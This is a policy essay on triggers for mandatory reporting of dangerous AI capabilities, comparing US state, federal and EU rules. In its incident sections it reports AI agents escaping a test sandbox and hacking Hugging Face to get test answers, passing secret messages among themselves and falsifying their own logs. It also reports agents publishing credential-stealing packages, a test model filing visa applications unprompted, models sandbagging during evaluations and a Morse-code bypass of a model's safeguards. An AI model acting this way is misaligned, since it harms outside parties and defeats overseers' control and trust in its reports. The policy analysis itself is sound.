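# What should trigger mandatory reporting of newly discovered AI capabilities

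## What a reporting trigger is and what it has to catch

A reporting trigger is a condition that obliges someone to report a newly discovered dangerous AI capability, usually to a government. AI developers test their most capable models for such capabilities, often before release, and occasionally find one. For example, a test might show that a model can find unknown flaws in software that power companies run, or coach a beginner through part of the work of making a pathogen. At that point no one has been harmed, and the developer may be the only party that knows about the capability.

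Without a trigger, whoever discovers a capability decides whether to report it. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) pointed out that companies were already testing for such capabilities, but that it was unclear what should happen after a positive result.

Two announcements from 2026 show how companies have chosen to disclose new capabilities. In July Anthropic described improved attacks that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and one on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet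 while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not publish their methods. Both decisions look sensible, but the December statement mentions no legal duty to report, and a company that was worse at judging what mattered, or had more to lose from disclosure, could have decided otherwise.

### Dual-use capabilities and how testers find them

A dual-use capability is something a model can do that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders. The term is a little awkward because export law uses "dual-use" for goods with both commercial and military applications. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed proposal for reporting such findings, acknowledges that no standard definition exists and takes its definition from a US presidential order of October 2023.

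That order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, refers to high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
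- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, but newer proposals use much the same list. The order covered models that someone could easily modify to show the dangerous performance, even if they did not show it yet. It also covered models whose developers had added safeguards against misuse. A model that refuses to answer still has the underlying ability, which anyone who gets past the refusal can use.

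Dual-use capabilities also have beneficial uses. O'Brien and colleagues note that the skill of finding unknown software flaws, which attackers could use to cripple infrastructure, also helps defenders find and patch them. So a report of a dual-use capability can alert defenders to a useful tool as well as warn of a threat.

Developers learn what a model can do mainly through evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a set of scored tasks, such as hacking problems, and is suited to testing for capabilities that someone already knows to look for. Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws in which testers act like adversaries and try whatever they think might work, so it may also reveal capabilities that no one had thought to test for.

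Both methods depend on elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do. A model may fail a task when a tester just asks, then succeed once the tester gives it software tools or more time, or trains it a little further on relevant material. Safeguards can also hide ability. OpenAI (2026) said it runs one of its cyber evaluations without the filters that normally block high-risk activity, to estimate the model's maximum skill.

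This means that testers can show a capability exists by eliciting it, but a failure to elicit it may only show that they did not try hard enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adds newer evidence that some models deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being tested. A trigger that depends on test results has every weakness of the testing, so a developer that tests less thoroughly will have less to report.

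### Capabilities and incidents

An incident is an event that has already happened, such as a breach, a harm, or an action a model took without instruction. Discovering a capability is different, though people often discuss the two together.

The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are an example of a discovery that involved no incident. Strictly speaking, the companies reported weaknesses in mathematics that had always existed. But the way they were discovered was also informative, because two laboratories had found such weaknesses separately while testing models, which suggests that others could do the same.

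An incident can be worth reporting more for how a model behaved than for how skilled it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed one such case in July 2026. It had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment) and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was supposed to stay inside the sandbox, so its escape was a problem even though posting to GitHub is not a dangerous ability.

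The breach in that article's headline was both at once. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their safeguards turned down for the test. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that abilities that had been theoretical until then also worked against real systems.

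An incident-reporting rule would cover this case because there was a victim. If the sandbox had held and the models had solved the same hacking problems from inside it, they would have been no less capable, but the rule would not have required a report.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list dangerous capabilities separately from concrete harms and safety incidents, which include near misses. They also point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports at the time, records tangible harms from systems already in use but not risks that people merely anticipate. Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that capability reports give a chance to prevent the worst incidents or at least make them less severe.

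A duty to report incidents is easier to write and much easier to enforce than a duty to report capabilities, because an incident has a date and often an injured party with reason to complain. A capability may appear only as a number in a company's internal test log. Mehta would send both kinds of report to the same government office, which seems reasonable, since the same people will often respond to both. The two kinds of report still need separately worded triggers.

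### From finder to defender

O'Brien and colleagues modelled their proposal loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a security researcher privately tells a software maker about a flaw so the maker can fix it before it becomes public. Under their proposal, a report passes through three stages.

A report starts with a finder, whoever first identifies the capability. This will usually be the developer's staff, but it could be an evaluator under contract, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a coordinator, an office that collects reports, sorts them by urgency and passes the important ones on to defenders, the parties that can do something about the danger. The relevant defenders depend on the capability. For a biological threat, they include a health agency and the companies that make DNA to order, while for a model that might escape control,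 the developer itself is the defender.

One of their worked examples shows how this path would work. Partway through training a model, a company finds that it has suddenly become much better at discovering and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US body responsible for protecting such systems. The agency verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little. The example is invented and written to end well, but it shows that the benefit comes from having that year to prepare.

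Governments can use that time to study which systems the capability threatens and to order tests of comparable models to learn how widespread it is. They can also ask DNA-synthesis companies to improve how they screen orders, make the developer guard the model against theft, warn allies, or tighten export controls. As O'Brien and colleagues stress, these measures work only while hostile parties either do not know that the capability is available or know but cannot get a model that has it. Theft could give them such a model overnight. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips may run on a single cluster of only a few.

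The December findings put the US government in this position. The National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that do not share the weaknesses. Its advisory, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, credited AI companies with disclosing their discoveries responsibly. Officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so the warning arrived with time to spare. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the advisory also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and a faster switch does not protect messages they have already captured.

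That case had two finders with good access to government and a defender that knew what to do. Other capabilities may have neither. Mehta says that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it, and that neither of the two US offices he proposes as coordinator has a mandate to require such reports. A good trigger cannot make up for a missing coordinator, because it can only ensure that a discovery is reported outside the organization that made it.

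### Why vague definitions fail in both directions

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Many independently complained that existing definitions of dual-use or dangerous capabilities are too vague, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as one of the firmer points of agreement in the interviews. The definition in the 2023 order has this problem. It covers models that "substantially" lower a barrier or pose a "serious" risk, but doesn't quantify either word. One official might reserve the top category for capabilities that could kill a thousand people, while another might include those that could kill ten.

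A vague trigger can lead developers to report too much or too little. A company that fears a penalty for silence will report anything that might count, and the office that receives the reports will struggle to find the ones that matter. A reporting law may protect companies from having their reports leaked or used against them, but that protection covers only the reports the law describes. A company that cannot tell whether its finding fits the description may keep quiet for fear of exposing trade secrets or inviting enforcement.

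Both can happen at once, in different companies or in different departments of the same one. As a result, a government that has heard nothing from a developer about biological capabilities cannot tell whether the developer found none or read the definition narrowly.

Better drafting would help, but probably not enough by itself, because lawmakers can define "serious" only as precisely as anyone can measure it. O'Brien and colleagues say that specifying which capabilities pose a serious risk will take investment in the science of evaluation and in risk modelling.

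### The four parts of a trigger

A working trigger has to specify what event must be reported, how sure someone must be that it has happened, how soon the report is due and who must make it. "Report dangerous capabilities" leaves these details open, so no one could follow it as a rule.

**The event** is what has to happen or come to light before the duty to report applies. Most of the argument over vague definitions is about this part.

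**The standard of belief** is how sure someone must be that the event has occurred, anywhere from suspicion to confirmed knowledge. Confirmation can be slow, and sometimes the developer can't provide it alone. O'Brien and colleagues' second worked example has researchers finding that an AI tool has become much better at designing viruses, which a military laboratory then has to validate by experiment. They also warn that checking a capability may itself be a crime, as when the only way to prove that a model can design a controlled substance is to make the substance.

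**The clock** is the time allowed for a report and the moment from which it runs. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that no one reporting a dual-use capability faced a specified deadline. The starting moment may be harder to set than the number of days, since evidence of a capability can build up over weeks of testing with no obvious day of discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported their cryptographic findings "promptly", but that they would not publish exact dates. Withholding the dates may be wise for security, but it prevents outsiders from judging how prompt the reports were.

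**The person obliged** is whoever breaks the law by staying silent. The developer is the natural choice, but in the virus-design example, academics testing the tool before its release discover the capability. They tell the company, which must then inform the coordinator. If the company does nothing, the academics need a protected way to go to the coordinator themselves. A contracted evaluator and the company may also disagree about whether a result is alarming. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle disputes in which the evaluator is alarmed and the company is not.

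Once these parts are in place, a trigger works as an if-then rule. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the general appeal of such rules, which is that they fix in advance who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when the moment will come. Sending a report does not stop a training run or delay a product, so the condition for reporting can be much easier to meet than the condition for a pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a government-run project should have a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would force a pause. The same reasoning applies to private companies, because the government has no lead time if the first report arrives on the day the danger becomes unacceptable.

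The remaining choice is which event should trigger a report, and there are three main candidates. A law could name a level of ability in advance and require a report when a model crosses it. OpenAI made a similar announcement in September 2026, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A law could instead require a report when experiments show uplift, meaning that people with the model are more likely to complete a harmful task than people who have only search engines, textbooks and older models. Or it could require a report as soon as qualified experts suspect a dangerous capability, before anyone has confirmed it.

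## What existing laws and orders oblige developers to report

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to report a dangerous capability as soon as its testers find it. Most require a report after an incident, usually only if someone has died or been injured. Governments do learn something about capabilities, but more slowly, for example from the risk assessment summaries that large developers must send to California every three months.

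For about a year, the US government required the makers of the largest models to give it their test results. That requirement ended in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced it.

### California's incident reports

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report:

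- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

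The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which gives the law a rough baseline, though only for information.

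A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

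Under these four definitions, a developer does not have to report a model that could design a pathogen or shut down a power grid until the model contributes to actual harm, unless it also deceives the developer. The legislature stated a much broader purpose in the act's findings, where it wrote that timely reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

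### California's summaries of internal risk assessments

SB 53's second reporting duty comes closer to covering capabilities. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Internal use matters because a company's staff and agents may work with a powerful model for months before outsiders can, and some models never go on sale.

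A summary is due even if no one has been hurt, but the duty covers only risks from internal use. A finding that a model would help a terrorist if the company released it might not count, since the danger would come from outsiders.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the AI law research group LawAI, and its companion recommendations for California identify two more weaknesses. The company has to summarize only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing less. The law also allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not authorize it to share the summaries. State emergency officials could therefore have a description of a new hacking ability without clear authority to send it to the federal agency that protects power and water systems.

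When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it may redact where needed to protect trade secrets or security. Publication at release is late for a dangerous capability, since defenders may learn of it on the same day as everyone else.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law but sets a different reporting deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches the California wording almost exactly. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services,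 which may also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. These duties begin on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed a similar law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That was ten days before Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also repeats the four kinds of incident. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's.

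Reasonable belief is a better standard than discovery, because a company can't delay its report by leaving an investigation unfinished. But the duty to report applies only when the company reasonably believes that an incident has already happened. Even if its engineers were almost certain that their model could help kill thousands of people, neither law would require the company to report this within 72 hours.

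New York came close to a broader rule. An earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, defined a safety incident by whether it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That would have covered many events in which no one was hurt, although it still required an event of some kind. The 2026 amendment brought the act closer to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

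### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one duty that directly concerns capabilities. Article 52 requires a company to notify the European Commission when its model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in the Act's most heavily regulated class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after it becomes known that it will. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before the model exists, which is earlier than any of the state laws require.

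The Commission learns from the notice that a powerful model is coming, but not whether it can write malware or design toxins. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than a certain amount of computing power, so a company may have to notify the Commission without having tested the model's capabilities.

Article 55 separately requires the makers of these models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

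This definition fits frontier models badly, according to LawAI. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. "Property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, a model could break into a company and copy its data without this counting as a serious incident.

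The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidance that interprets the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also includes them. The Code's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a deadline. But the Code is voluntary, and neither it nor the guidance binds the courts.

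Companies that sign the Code also agree to report the results of model evaluations run with full elicitation. This is probably the closest thing to a capability report in any current regime, but it is part of the paperwork for putting a model on the EU market and does not serve as an early warning.

### The order of 2023

Newer proposals still borrow Executive Order 14110's list of dual-use capabilities, but the order's own reporting duty was simpler. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing the largest models had to give the Commerce Department ongoing reports on their red-team test results, their training, and how they protected the weights.

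President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report harmless test results along with alarming ones, so a company could not withhold a result by defining "serious" narrowly. The drawback was that officials had to find the alarming results themselves. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would have been slow for an urgent finding. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order.

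The table compares these duties. New York and Illinois also require summaries of internal-use assessments, on much the same terms as California.

| Rule | Event | Standard of belief | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Developer has discovered the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority |
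| California SB 53, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | None | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same four kinds | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | Same four kinds | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
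| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model meets, or will meet, the condition for systemic risk | Knowledge | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches on the Commission's reading | Under the Code, reasonable suspicion of the model's role | Without undue delay; two to fifteen days under the Code | AI Office |
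| Executive Order 14110, rescinded January 2025 | Results of red-team tests | None | Ongoing | Commerce Department |

### The US federal position in late 2026

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for government access to models on a voluntary basis. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) found no broad federal requirement to disclose "alarming new capabilities" or dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. Some general laws can apply once there is harm. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These laws may not cover a worrying test result that involves no data breach, injured consumer or effect on investors.

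On October 9, 2026, the federal government's Super Intelligence Force stated that incident reporting is mandatory. It left key terms undefined, and a company can't comply with much confidence until it knows which incidents it must report and by when.

A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on some of the same issues. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. The ninth practice is notifying the government. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried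 a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

This is much broader than the state definitions, since it requires no injury and covers events inside a company's own test environment. It still does not cover the discovery of a capability, because an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A model that finds a flaw in a water utility's software at a tester's request is following instructions. Most capability evaluations work this way, so even their worst results would not be control incidents. The guidance also leaves a system of severity scores for future work, so companies must decide for themselves which incidents are grave.

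State law is one way guidance like this could become binding. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident rules if the federal standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the substitute and then fails to follow it violates SB 53. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, although Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

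Several bills in Congress would go further. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require companies to report dangerous behavior by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if it caused no harm. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill had been introduced but not passed when Merken and Scarcella wrote.

Three larger proposals rely more on inspection: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None was law on December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators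 inside AI companies. The wording of a reporting trigger would matter less because officials could find dangerous capabilities themselves, but it would still matter for capabilities a company discovers between inspections or in a model no inspector has examined.

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's hacking test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service connected to the outside, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. About 1,200 agents found a place where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to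 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some falsified parts of their own activity logs.

At a state assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The hack clearly fell outside most of the definition. No one stole model weights. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no one died or suffered bodily injury. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic risks, but this one caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

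It is less clear whether the rule on deception applied. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and falsifying logs is arguably deception against the developer. Whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to determine. LawAI says a developer cannot make that judgment with confidence, and a company's lawyers have good reason to be cautious about it. It is also unclear whether the main model involved counts as a frontier model, since public data do not show whether its training passed 10^26 operations.

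OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is less clear whether it had to. If serious harm to property means only physical damage, there was no serious incident. Under the Commission's broader reading there was one, but the Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and the main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI finds the strongest basis for a duty to report in a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the incident and which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way. Because the Act covers indirect involvement, a report about Sol would also have to describe the internal model.

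Two other episodes suggest that this should not reassure the EU much. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The people deciding whether to report the RubyGems episode may also have thought it less serious, a judgment that an unclear rule leaves to them.

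The breach has changed some positions. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, believes it would have covered the hack. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The act requires yearly advice on updating its definitions, but only those that determine which models and companies it covers. A separate order, N-9-26, now directs state officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss of control like that in the Hugging Face incident.

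### A test model that filed visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications. That fact alone does not fit any of the four kinds of incident in the state laws, because filing a form injures no one and need not involve deceiving the developer. It does not fit the EU definition well either, because there was no obvious damage to property or infrastructure, and an application sent through the normal channel is not really a cybersecurity breach.

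The voluntary federal guidance fits this case better. It gives unauthorized interactions with outside parties as an example of what a control incident can involve, so the filings would count if they were significant and no one had told the model to make them. The filings are little evidence of dangerous skill, since plenty of ordinary software can fill in a form. They matter because of what the model did with access to the outside world, and officials who wanted to hear about such events had to rely on the company to report them voluntarily.

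### How many reports developers have filed

The public does not know how many reports developers have filed under SB 53. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public will have to wait for anonymized annual summaries, which Cal OES must produce starting January 1, 2027. The equivalent summaries start in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

The number of incident reports may well be zero. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A count of zero would not show whether developers are complying. The number of internal-use summaries will be more informative, because large developers must submit them on a schedule.

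### Whether a reporting duty should depend on harm

The case for harm-based triggers is mostly practical. Deaths and injuries leave records, so a company can usually tell when one has happened and a court can check. They are also rare, so the burden is small for companies and for an emergency office that also handles fires and earthquakes. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow law also has a better chance of passing. Eight members of Congress opposed SB 1047 as a response to "hypothetical" concerns. Newsom vetoed that bill, and California enacted SB 53 the following year.

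*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma that SB 53 is meant to address. In its account, a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that delays may leave people exposed. The law's approach is to collect evidence first and regulate later. That aim is reasonable, but it is also an argument against the narrow trigger, because a rule that did not require a report of the year's best-known AI incident will not collect much evidence.

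Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic criticism in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten documented incidents. They also compared existing laws and found that, in most cases, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act require a report only after harm has occurred. The only clear exception they found in SB 53 is its rule on deception. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of the ten incidents differently, but the finding about harm depends mainly on the legal texts, which support it. SB 53 is slightly narrower than they describe. They include property damage among the results that make a theft of model weights reportable, but the law's reporting definition counts only death and bodily injury.

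Their best point is that developers and investigators may know different things. A developer may see that a model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that a thief has copied its weights, but any harm will happen elsewhere, and the people who investigate it may never learn that a model was involved. This weakens the claim that harm-based triggers are clear. A company that knows its weights were stolen may never learn whether the theft led to an injury, and so whether it owed California a report.

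Gomez and colleagues propose that escalation should come before harm when three conditions hold together:

- the time in which anyone could intervene is short;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if no one acts;
- no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

They take the idea from World Health Organization rules that require countries to report even a single case of smallpox at once. Their own list for immediate escalation includes help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of control.

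For newly discovered capabilities, the second condition is too strict. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 would probably not have met it, because officials saw no immediate threat, yet the early report was valuable. The conditions make more sense for their original purpose, deciding when to call for international coordination. Telling one national office is a much smaller step and can be justified by a much lower probability of harm. Gomez and colleagues also apply their criteria to what models do in actual use, and treat red-teaming before release separately.

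Other critics would keep the clarity of harm-based rules but trigger reporting earlier. LawAI recommends that California require developers to report any theft of unreleased weights, any circumvention of their controls and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm follows. A company can observe these events, so it would not have to estimate catastrophic risk to know whether it must report. Developers would also report near misses and any other incident they believe bears materially on public safety. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, likewise recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The main drawback would be more reports, some about trivial escapes from badly built sandboxes.

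These changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but they would still not cover capabilities that testers find without any incident. For those, LawAI proposes replacing California's internal-use summaries with quarterly risk reports. If a large developer determined that one of its models had, or was likely to gain, a potentially catastrophic capability, it would have to say so in its next report. The developer would also have 24 hours to update Cal OES whenever a risk rose well above the level it last reported. California would then have a real duty to report capabilities, but it would apply only once the developer had made such a determination, and the developer would still set most of the thresholds itself.

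## Crossing a named capability threshold

A reporting trigger can name a dangerous ability in advance and require a report once a model has it. AI companies already set thresholds like this in their own safety policies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls such abilities "tripwire capabilities", because reaching one sets off a planned response, such as stronger security, a halt to training or a notice to the authorities. In the companies' current policies, the response is mostly stronger safeguards, but a law could require a report at the same kind of threshold.

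### From a threat to a notice

Suppose a developer worries that its models could help someone attack water supplies. It would get from that worry to a report in six steps:

1. It describes a threat model, meaning a specific route from the AI model to serious harm. Here, a small criminal group uses the model to shut off a city's water.
2. It names the ability the group would need from the model, such as breaking into industrial control systems without an expert's help.
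3. It builds a test of that ability, in which the model attacks copies of real control systems inside a sandbox.
4. It sets a cut-off score, say eight successful break-ins out of ten.
5. It tests the model with the tools and computing power a real attacker might have, and compares the result with the cut-off.
6. If the model meets the cut-off, the developer notifies the coordinator.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes.

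Companies say much less about the fourth step. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that only xAI had named the benchmarks it would use, and even xAI had not said which scores would trigger which response. Anthropic had decent reasons for giving up prespecified tests in 2024. Such tests can miss new risks or give warnings too early, and the company's most accurate tests kept changing. Leaving the tests unspecified may work for an internal policy, but it would make a poor law, because a developer that picks the cut-off after seeing the score can always pick one the model did not reach.

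OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how much can depend on judgment. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on a few days of evaluations and on experts' assessments, and published it the next day. But the post gave no cut-off score, so nobody outside the company could check how close the call was.

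### Three thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are easiest to compare on biological and chemical weapons, because all three have thresholds for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes these weapons among the areas it tracks, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes its High threshold.

| Company | Whom the model must be able to help | What it must help them do |
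|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create "known biological or chemical threats" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | Carry out attacks, including radiological and nuclear ones, that add expected harm on a severe scale |

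A model could cross some of these thresholds and not others, even though they sound alike. A model that gives real help to a trained group with a modest budget, but whose help beginners can't follow to the end, might cross only Google DeepMind's threshold. A model that could coach a beginner through making a small amount of a known toxin might cross OpenAI's, which does not mention scale, but not Anthropic's. All three also depend on uplift, which is hard to measure.

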